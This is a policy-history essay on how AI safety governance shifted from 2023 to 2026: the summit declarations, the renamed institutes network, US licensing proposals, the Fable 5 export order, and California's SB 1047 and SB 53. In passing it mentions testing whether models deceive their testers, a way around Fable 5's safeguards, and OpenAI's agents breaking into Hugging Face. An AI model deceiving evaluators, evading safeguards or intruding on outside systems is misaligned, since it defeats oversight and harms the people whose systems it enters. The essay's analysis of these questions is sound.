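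Vice-President Vance opened his speech by saying that he was not there that morning to talk about AI safety, which had been the title of an earlier conference. Shivaram (2025) reported in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* that he wanted to talk about AI opportunity instead. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025).

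The summit had dropped "safety" from its title almost nine months before Vance addressed it, as he acknowledged in his opening line. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, therefore gave him too much credit when it claimed in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that the speech had "reset the global dialogue" on AI policy. The speech was still important because it announced a change in the American position. Friendly governments now knew that they would annoy Washington if they put safety back at the centre of the next meeting.

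### Delhi and the American signature

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasted the Bletchley summit, a closed event about risks, with the Delhi summit, where the hosts admitted 300,000 people and showed off India's own AI industry. The trustworthiness of AI systems was one of seven pillars on the Delhi agenda. The others included access to AI resources, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth.

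The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with a list of its supporters, does not contain the word "safety". In a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They left out weapons and loss of control, as they had in Paris. "Voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration made no concrete commitments.

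Ninety countries eventually endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Nigeria and South Africa had signed in Paris but are not on the Delhi list, which does not necessarily mean they refused.

| Summit | Place of safety on the agenda | Severe risks in the text | Countries that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | The whole subject | Misuse, and systems that do not act as their makers intend | 28 |
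| Seoul, 2024 | One of three priorities | Weapons, evading human oversight, thresholds | 27 (ministers' statement) |
| Paris, 2025 | Part of "trust", one of five topics | None specified | 57, without the US or UK |
| Delhi, 2026 | Part of "trustworthiness", one of seven pillars | None specified | 90, with the US and UK |

Comparing the Paris and Delhi texts helps explain why the United States signed the Delhi declaration. In Paris, governments called for "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and for a global dialogue on AI governance. The Delhi declaration contains none of this language and instead promises respect for national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in a speech quoted in IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026), and he dismissed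 climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

The negotiators in Delhi had therefore avoided most of what he disliked, and may well have done so to get the United States to sign. But other governments also like voluntary rules and national sovereignty. China and Russia would not have objected to either, and India had its own reasons to want a text that nearly everyone could sign.

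In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios also called the progression of summit titles from safety to action to impact "clearly a positive development", but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He could easily have claimed the new titles as an American victory. He had a motive to play down the changes because he was asking for more, but his remark at least suggests that a government couldn't satisfy Washington just by changing a title.

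Companies made new voluntary promises in Delhi too. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called them "safety commitments", but the first concerned data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Such data may be useful for studying AI's effects on work, but it does little to stop a dangerous release. In Delhi, both Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, still called for safety, Kapoor (2026) reported in *India AI summit*.

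### What the hosts wanted

The hosts' interest in investment, development and access explains the summit titles better than pressure from Washington does. France wanted AI companies to invest in Paris. India wanted affordable access to AI and an audience for its engineers, and on the sidelines of its summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. A country without an advanced model of its own has little to do at a meeting about testing other countries' models. Adding skills, energy and computing power to the agenda gives it a reason to come, which matters because any lasting agreement on AI would eventually need its support.

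This defence of the wider agenda is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why severe risks had to be left out. The Seoul ministers covered innovation and inclusivity at length and still addressed weapons and deception. Wider attendance didn't rule out such language either, since the Bletchley signatories included China and numbered 28, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France and India probably had other priorities, and when a summit has five or seven themes, a subject needs a determined sponsor to get more than a sentence. Britain had been that sponsor at Bletchley and Seoul, but it did not sign the Paris statement.

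The organised opposition was active early enough to have influenced France, since Andreessen had published his manifesto seven months before the Seoul declaration. But Macron had an obvious economic reason of his own to choose an optimistic title, and neither he nor Bouverot is known to have mentioned pressure from American investors. Some of the support for dropping "safety" also came from critics at the AI Fringe who wanted governments to address more harms, which is another reason for caution about attributing the change to the organised opposition.

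Seth and Sankarapu did not show that each renaming had an independent cause, as they claimed. The dates support the claim for the French title. It is weaker for Delhi, because by then every government knew what the Trump administration thought of the word "safety", and the Delhi text suited that administration unusually well.

### The network's new name

The leaders at Seoul had also agreed to build a network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco two weeks after Trump's election. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its ten members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety".

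A little over a year later, the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change became public on 8 December 2025, and MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator, and all ten members stayed.

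The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and that the network's purpose was to help the science of evaluation keep pace with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", and his department linked public trust to wider adoption, new jobs and business growth. They were describing a group of testers in the same language used at the Paris and Delhi summits.

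The new name describes the network's work fairly accurately. The leaders at Seoul suggested that the institutes share information about models' capabilities and risks, and exchange evaluations or create them together. According to the British government's account of the network's first year, the members mostly exchanged knowledge about how to evaluate AI. But the Seoul leaders also suggested monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, which fits less easily under "measurement, evaluation and science".

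After the change, the members met in Seoul and issued a guide to good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Such a guide can matter because if two institutes test the same model in different ways and get different answers, a developer can quote whichever result it prefers. Members also continued to test together, at least in pairs, as the British and American bodies did in mid-2026.

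The old name had also become awkward. By December 2025 neither the British nor the American member was still called a safety institute, and the EU's AI Office never had been. The network could have adopted a neutral name simply to fix this mismatch, or to keep the United States as a member. Lutnick had told the American centre to oppose burdensome regulation abroad, and its staff might have struggled to justify belonging to something with "safety" in the title. Both explanations would lead to the same name, membership and bland press release, but a record of who proposed the change would help to distinguish them.

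If the aim of dropping the word "safety" was to keep the United States as a member, it worked. The companies whose models the other members wanted to test were American, so a US departure would have hurt those members far more than dropping the word.

### Governments that stayed with safety

Japan, South Korea and Canada launched AI safety institutes around the time of the Seoul summit, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. The December 2025 announcement of the network's new name did not include a new name for any of the three institutes.

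Eight of the network's ten members signed the Paris statement, including Japan, South Korea and Canada. The two that refused were Britain, which renamed its institute three days later, and the United States, which renamed its own within four months. The refusals did not cause the renamings. In each country, both decisions probably had the same cause, which in Washington was a new administration hostile to its predecessor's AI policy and in London was partly a wish to stay close to that administration. Two cases are suggestive at best, and Japan and Canada signed even though they too had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with Trump.

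South Korea is the clearest example of a government adding legal duties while a network it belonged to dropped the word "safety". The network changed its name in December 2025, and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect the following month. Seth and Sankarapu listed the act among 17 laws, guidelines and other instruments that at least 13 jurisdictions had adopted or strengthened since 2019. Many of these are voluntary, and the two researchers doubted that anyone could verify the strongest safety claims in them. Still, South Korea was adding rules at home, so its membership in the renamed network hardly meant that it was abandoning safety.

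The scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio also kept the word "safety" in its name. The leaders at Seoul called it the International AI Safety Report in 2024, and Seth and Sankarapu cited it under the same name in 2026. There was less reason to rename the report than an institute, because the ministers at Seoul had described it as independent and writing it does not depend on companies lending unreleased models.

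## The proposal to license AI developers in Washington

The safety institutes could test a model but could not stop its release. In 2023 several senators and the head of OpenAI proposed a licensing law that would let a federal agency test models and block their release. Congress never enacted such a law, but in June 2026 the US government still took an American model off the market for nearly three weeks.

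### What a licence would have required

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, as the other witnesses. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He left the most important choice open, because a government can refuse permission under a licensing system but only learns that a model exists under a registration system. At the hearing he also proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models (Fortune, 2025). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey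 Graham supported a federal AI agency that day.

The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that September. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), the copy in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants.

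These conditions concern a company's procedures more than its models. Blumenthal and Hawley did not say which test results would justify refusing a license, or whether a company with good procedures would need fresh permission for each new model.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper published that July by 24 researchers, discussed licensing in more detail. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and one of the main contributors, Jade Leung, later became chief technology officer of Britain's institute. The paper treated licensing as the strictest of several tools, after voluntary certification and penalties for breaking safety standards. Unlike penalties, which follow a violation, a licence can prevent one. The paper compared licensing with the permissions governments already require in aviation, banking, power generation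 and drug manufacturing.

They also distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. Their reasons for licensing development were that thieves might steal a model before its release and that a company might use a dangerous model internally without ever selling it. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that requiring it for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted. They therefore argued for preparing to license developers rather than starting at once.

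### An example: from training to release

Suppose a company plans to train a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. None of the three texts contains a complete procedure, but the senators supplied an oversight body and Anderljung and colleagues supplied the standards it might apply. Together they would work roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the company applies for a development licence. It shows the oversight body that it can protect the model from theft, that it keeps a register of safety incidents and that it has assessed the risks of the training run.
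2. During and immediately after training, its staff test whether the model helps with weapons. They compare it with what an amateur could do without it, because a model that only repeats easily available instructions adds little danger.
3. They also test how controllable the model is. They check whether users can get round its refusals and whether it can deceive its testers about what it can do.
4. Outside experts examine the model, with enough access, money and time to make the check more than superficial, and report to the oversight body.
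5. The company applies for a deployment licence. It may release a model with no severe risk freely, and a riskier one only with suitable safeguards. If no safeguards are adequate, it may not release the model at all.
6. After release, the company keeps looking for new dangers and repeats the assessment if it finds any. It keeps its licence only while it meets the standards.

The institutes already run tests like those in steps 2 to 4 when companies let them. The oversight body's legal power lies in steps 1 and 5, where it could refuse permission. Step 5 is also the hardest to apply fairly, because someone has to decide how much help to an amateur is too much.

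### Opponents of government permission

The best-known ideological objection, made in Andreessen's 2023 essays, is that safety rules protect large companies from smaller competitors. Getting a licence takes money and time, and a firm with hundreds of millions of users can spare both more easily than a start-up can. This view would explain why the head of the leading company asked for one. Critics close to the Trump White House were still making the same argument in September 2026, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV, *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

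Supporters of licensing usually reply that the rules would apply only above a threshold, so they wouldn't affect small firms. This is reassuring for companies that don't aim to build the most advanced models, but less so for a company about to catch up with the leaders. That company matters most for competition, and it would bear the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. Even if the objection is right about who would profit, it doesn't show that the rule is unnecessary, just as passengers still need strict airline inspections even though these may benefit airlines with good safety departments.

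Other opponents distrust the government more than the companies. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a conservative commentary on a 2026 bill that would require federal approval, accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous but doubted that Washington could supervise it. It cited the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 and Amtrak's losses, but admitted that such comparisons prove little. Its better argument was that officials could use their control over AI systems for political ends.

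Recent experience gives that argument some support. If the White House did push out the director of the federal testing centre after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, it might also have pressed a licensing agency to refuse Anthropic a licence. Blumenthal and Hawley had tried to prevent such abuses by making the oversight body independent and its staff subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. This would make interference harder, but a president could still appoint loyalists to the board.

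### Doubts among people who feared the risks

Many researchers who took severe risks seriously had practical doubts about licensing, mainly because nobody had a reliable test of whether a model was dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the field lacked a comprehensive set of methods for finding dangerous capabilities, and that existing tests relied too much on the tester's judgement. Without better tests, an oversight body could refuse harmless models or approve dangerous ones. Approving a dangerous model might be worse than having no licence, because the public would take the approval as a reason to relax.

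The body could license companies based on their procedures instead of certifying that their models are safe. It can check whether a company has guarded its model and let outsiders test it, even when nobody can prove that the model is harmless. The senators' framework took this approach, but a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was open to a licensing agency but wrote that policymakers first needed to define key elements of the scheme. Scholars were still working on such problems a year later. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites studies by Neel Guha and colleagues on whether licensing and similar rules are technically and institutionally feasible, and by Daniel Carpenter on the pitfalls of approval regulation.

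Open models raised a separate difficulty, because a developer that has released one can no longer watch how people use it or add safeguards to every copy. A licence that required continuous monitoring would therefore amount to a ban on open release above the threshold. Some supporters wanted such a ban. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime and for government to prevent the free sharing of sufficiently capable models, in testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quoted.

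Such a ban could sacrifice large benefits. Open models let academics study systems they could never afford to build, and give small firms an alternative to buying access from OpenAI or Google. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that open release was often a public good. They compared restricting the riskiest models to keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a software flaw usually has a known repair. Developers may have none for a model that can help design a weapon, so the delay could become permanent.

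Anderljung and colleagues also worried that an agency with less expertise than the companies it regulates could come to depend on them for information and then for its opinions, a problem scholars call regulatory capture. They proposed remedies such as consulting independent experts, rotating staff between roles, and requiring a waiting period before people could move between the agency and the industry. They also feared that early rules would lock in outdated knowledge or burden research that makes AI safer, so they recommended that governments invest in standards and expertise before requiring licences. The American testing centre's flat budget suggests that Washington made little of that investment over the next three years.

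Better tests, more skilled officials and lighter burdens on small firms would have answered most of the researchers' doubts, but not Andreessen's objection to slowing AI down at all.

### How support faded

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023). Nearly three years later, Congress had still not enacted any federal framework for AI, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* in The Business Times.

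Altman's public position had changed by then. In May 2025 he told senators that America's continued success in AI would require "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune called the testimony "worlds away" from what he had said in 2023. He still supported some regulation, but licensing would slow companies down, because they would have to wait for a decision before releasing a model.

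He may have changed his mind about the risks, or about whether government could handle them, but it is at least as likely that his company's interests had changed. In 2023 he was speaking six months after ChatGPT's release, when few people in Washington understood the technology and OpenAI had much to gain from appearing responsible. By 2025 he was speaking to a Republican Senate that wanted to hear how America would stay ahead of China. Competition and a change of government would both tend to produce such a shift. The election fund Leading the Future cannot explain it, because the fund was launched three months after he spoke in 2025. Brockman's donations to the fund also mean that at least one of OpenAI's leaders was financing the organised opposition rather than giving in to it.

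Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House for more than a year after the end of 2023, Blumenthal's target for a bill, but Congress enacted no licensing law. Some of licensing's supporters then lost the power to promote it in January 2025, when Republicans took control of the Senate, which cost Blumenthal his chair, and Trump replaced a president who had been more willing to regulate AI. These changes may have ended the proposal's prospects, but they do not explain why those prospects were already poor.

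Support for licensing had also been weaker than the hearing made it appear. Andreessen and his allies had always opposed it. Most of the experts who wrote about it favourably had attached conditions, and the AI company staff who contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation* did so without committing their employers. The paper cited polls in which 52% and 70% of Americans supported government approval before release, but those supporters could still disagree about which agency should give approval, what test it should use and who should pay.

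There is little direct evidence that organised opposition defeated the proposal. AFP's account of Congress describes heavy lobbying and political donations by technology companies, which probably discouraged legislators. Still, an ambitious proposal with no detailed text and no settled test of danger could fail in Congress without much opposition.

### Anthropic's proposal and the Fable 5 order

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI releases. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios wrote that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to secure its dominance.

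Anthropic's accompanying framework would require independent testing for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would cover models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial limits answer the complaint about entrenchment, but they would exempt a start-up below both, even if its model were dangerous.

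Under a licensing system, a company must wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas under a blocking power it may go ahead unless the government stops it. The difference matters most when an agency is short of staff, because a backlog delays releases under licensing but not under a blocking power. Amodei's proposal lies somewhere between the two, because he compared it to aircraft regulation, according to The Decoder, and wanted models to pass inspections before release.

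Two days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, his company, Anthropic, received a government order under export control rules, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign members of its own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable both models for all customers to comply.

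The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software weaknesses. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reported Anthropic's claim that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic also warned that applying this standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. These claims came from the company whose product had been withdrawn, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right about the danger.

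The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and customers began regaining access on 1 July (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* called the episode a recall, which is more accurate than calling it a refused licence because the models were already on sale. But a power to recall can work like a requirement for approval, because developers who fear losing a product overnight have good reason to show it to officials early and wait for a sign that they do not object. Only ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order saying that its voluntary testing scheme should not be interpreted as a basis for compulsory licensing. The export order did not formally break that promise, but it showed that the government had other ways to halt a release.

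One order, lifted within three weeks, did not give the United States a licensing system in practice. Anthropic said it had worked with the American government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this informal consent did not protect it from the order. A licensing law would probably have given the company a published standard and a formal decision it could appeal. Opponents of licensing had hoped to limit the government's power over AI, but without a law, officials could still stop a model and had fewer rules to follow.

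### OpenAI's call and the return of approval

Earlier that June, OpenAI had published its own proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). It would build national rules on the laws that states were already passing and make the Commerce Department's testing centre the main federal body for frontier AI safety. Khan (2026) noted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint appeared alongside a draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and in the week that Altman met congressional leaders. According to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, in the newsletter thezvi, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety in return for federal rules.

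OpenAI's appeal became more urgent on 9 September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements before Congress adjourned in December. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, better cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of how close AI was to improving itself. The rules would apply to a handful of well-funded laboratories, and he did not want them to restrict open models "by another name". He answered the charge that OpenAI wanted to entrench itself by saying that the leading laboratories currently wrote their own rules, so public standards would spread power more widely.

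Lehane wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he did not ask for a licence. He left open who would decide that a particular company had reached that point, a question a licence would settle. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, read the proposal as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", but the only gate in Lehane's article is one that OpenAI had set up for its own internal use.

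He attributed the new position to the recent jump in AI capabilities. The timing supports this explanation, since OpenAI's own agents had just shown how badly things could go wrong, and he admitted that the company was now supporting some California bills it had previously declined to endorse. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Reuters noted, and had a strong reason to repair its reputation. Independent tests and incident reports would also burden it much less than waiting for permission. Both what it had learned and its commercial interests may have led OpenAI to the proposal.

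Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed much stricter rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new cabinet department had rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the AP report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill in a personal capacity.

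This bill would revive approval before release, but Sanders and Casar would also ban the most capable models outright, whereas Altman had wanted a way to approve very capable models. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Brockman had just described GPT-6 Astra as the start of an era of AI that does roughly that, so a strict regulator might conclude that the ban already applied to a product on sale. The bill would also give the decisions to a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss, which makes Blaze Media's worry about political interference more serious than it would be for the independent body proposed in 2023.

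| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Before release | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Models above a capability threshold | Licence or registration | A new federal agency |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Developer obtains a licence | An independent oversight body, though the grounds are unclear |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Large developers' most powerful models | Independent tests | The government |
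| OpenAI, September 2026 | A handful of leading laboratories | Common tests and independent assessment | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Advanced AI, with a ban on superintelligence | Federal approval | A Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September 2026 to speed up other pending AI oversight bills. Unfinished bills expire when that Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. They will also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

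## California moves from SB 1047 to SB 53

Congress enacted no law on advanced AI, but California's legislature passed bills in 2024 and 2025, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 requires far less of developers. The sponsor and the governor were the same in both years, which makes it easier than in Washington or London to see what an advocate of AI safety gave up and to judge whether opponents forced him to.

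### SB 1047 was not a licensing bill

SB 1047 would not have made developers wait for official permission, though people often describe it as a licensing bill. Under the first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer would decide for itself, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". Making one meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer would certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury, but would not need the office's approval. Seth and Sankarapu were therefore wrong to call these determinations third-party.

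A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model if it took precautions, including protection against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It had to hold back only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The final version that the California Legislature passed, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped the determination but kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still judge the risk, and it could send its statement of compliance to the state attorney general up to 30 days after release. The attorney general could then sue if the developer had broken the law.

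This gave companies more freedom than a licence would have, but less legal certainty, because a company might not have learned what counted as an "unreasonable" risk until it was in court.

### The three texts compared

The first column of the table describes SB 1047 as of March 2024, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). All three texts measure a model's size by the number of calculations used to train it.

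| | SB 1047, early 2024 | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in computing costs; some costly modified versions | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Duties before release | Determine that the model is safe, or test it and add safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Safety protocol, tests and reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
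| Shutdown capability | Required unless the developer has determined that the model is safe | Required before training | Not required |
| Audits | By third parties "as appropriate" | Independent, every year from 2026 | None; developers describe any use of outside assessors |
| Liability | Damages, shutdown or deletion of the model after harm or an imminent threat | Damages and court orders | For missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or breaking one's own framework |
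| New state body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models | None with power over developers |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | 10% of the cost of computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

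A large company's tests might show that its new model could give an attacker precise instructions for disabling a power grid. In that case, the August 2024 bill would have barred the company from releasing the model until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level, although no official would have checked beforehand. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own framework. It bars the release only if the company promised in that framework to withhold such a model, and the company may have to pay up to $1 million if it releases the model anyway.

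SB 1047 would also have required owners of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model. SB 53 has no such requirement. Both bills included CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers who cannot afford the machines that large companies use.

### How SB 1047 changed during 2024

At least one revision to SB 1047 mostly reframed the bill rather than weakening it. In April, the California Legislature's marked-up text made the safety determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". This sounded more modest, but a developer that did not claim the exemption still had to take every precaution.

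The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later proposed amendments to "clarify and strengthen" the bill by abolishing the exemption, requiring outside audits from 2028 and creating the Board of Frontier Models. The final version would have required the audits from 2026.

Other changes before the final vote favoured developers. Legislators cut the Frontier Model Division and dropped the threat of perjury charges from compliance statements. They also removed a duty to publish uniform prices for access to models, which had little to do with safety. The most important change was to the legal standard. The April version required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. By late August, the developer had to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable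 risks. Reasonable care is the ordinary language of negligence law, under which a company that was careful enough can escape liability even when something goes wrong.

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, attributes the August amendments to advice from industry. The general direction of the amendments is consistent with this, but the published drafts do not identify who asked for each change. A company that suggests amendments may want a workable law rather than no law.

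### The campaign and the veto

By April 2024 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and a coalition of trade associations opposed SB 1047, but the bill had support from technology companies and labour organisations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. *Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges* (Lacourt, 2024) named Meta and Alphabet among the companies the bill had agitated. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises large companies had already made.

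Opponents of the bill argued mainly on economic grounds. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) said it would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's position as the world's AI hub. But the Chamber also called regulation to promote AI safety "critical", whereas Andreessen held that slowing AI causes deaths.

The claim about innovation is strongest for open models, though it sounds exaggerated for a bill aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train. Under the final text, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or certain versions modified by others, would cause critical harm. A company might therefore have stopped publishing its best models, which would have hurt start-ups and academics who had no duties under the bill.

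The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it, siding with most of Silicon Valley and several leading Democrats, according to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024), but he had also signed over a dozen more specific AI bills in the previous month.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to large systems even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI's capabilities were developing.

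Newsom rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe or leave AI regulation to the federal government. But he also noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and their presence gave him an economic reason to listen to the California Chamber of Commerce.

Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far (TechRepublic, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). The two objections are compatible, since a law can cover the wrong models and still burden their makers too much. SB 53 addressed the second objection by lightening the duties on large models, but it did not address the first, which would have required covering some smaller ones.

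### The working group's case for disclosure

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that experts would help California write better rules. Three people led the working group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and, after public comments, a final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

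The group argued that developers know more than anyone else about their models' capabilities and risks, and that outsiders cannot write sensible rules without that knowledge. It compared the situation to that of tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. If developers had to publish their models' risks and the precautions they took, the group argued, researchers and officials could check those claims and learn which precautions worked.

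Disclosure before release would still miss problems that appear only in use. The group therefore recommended that the law require developers to report serious incidents and allow users to report them voluntarily. It also favoured protecting employees who reveal a danger even when nobody has broken a law, because a company can ignore its own safety policy without acting illegally.

This approach partly addresses the Collingridge dilemma. Disclosure is less burdensome than a ban and produces the evidence a later legislature would need for stricter rules. The approach works only if serious harm comes gradually enough for people to learn from smaller incidents. If the first major incident is a catastrophe, even an excellent reporting system will only help explain it afterward.

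Li and her colleagues wanted independent evaluations as well as companies' own accounts. They warned that rules based on a developer's size could miss small companies with powerful models, citing DeepSeek as an example. They also recommended that governments be able to replace their thresholds as well as adjust the numbers.

Newsom had commissioned the report, so his signing a bill based on it is weak evidence that the report changed his mind. Still, the argument for disclosure does not depend on his motives. It would apply even in a state with no AI industry to protect, provided developers knew more than the government.

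### What Wiener took from the report, and what he cut

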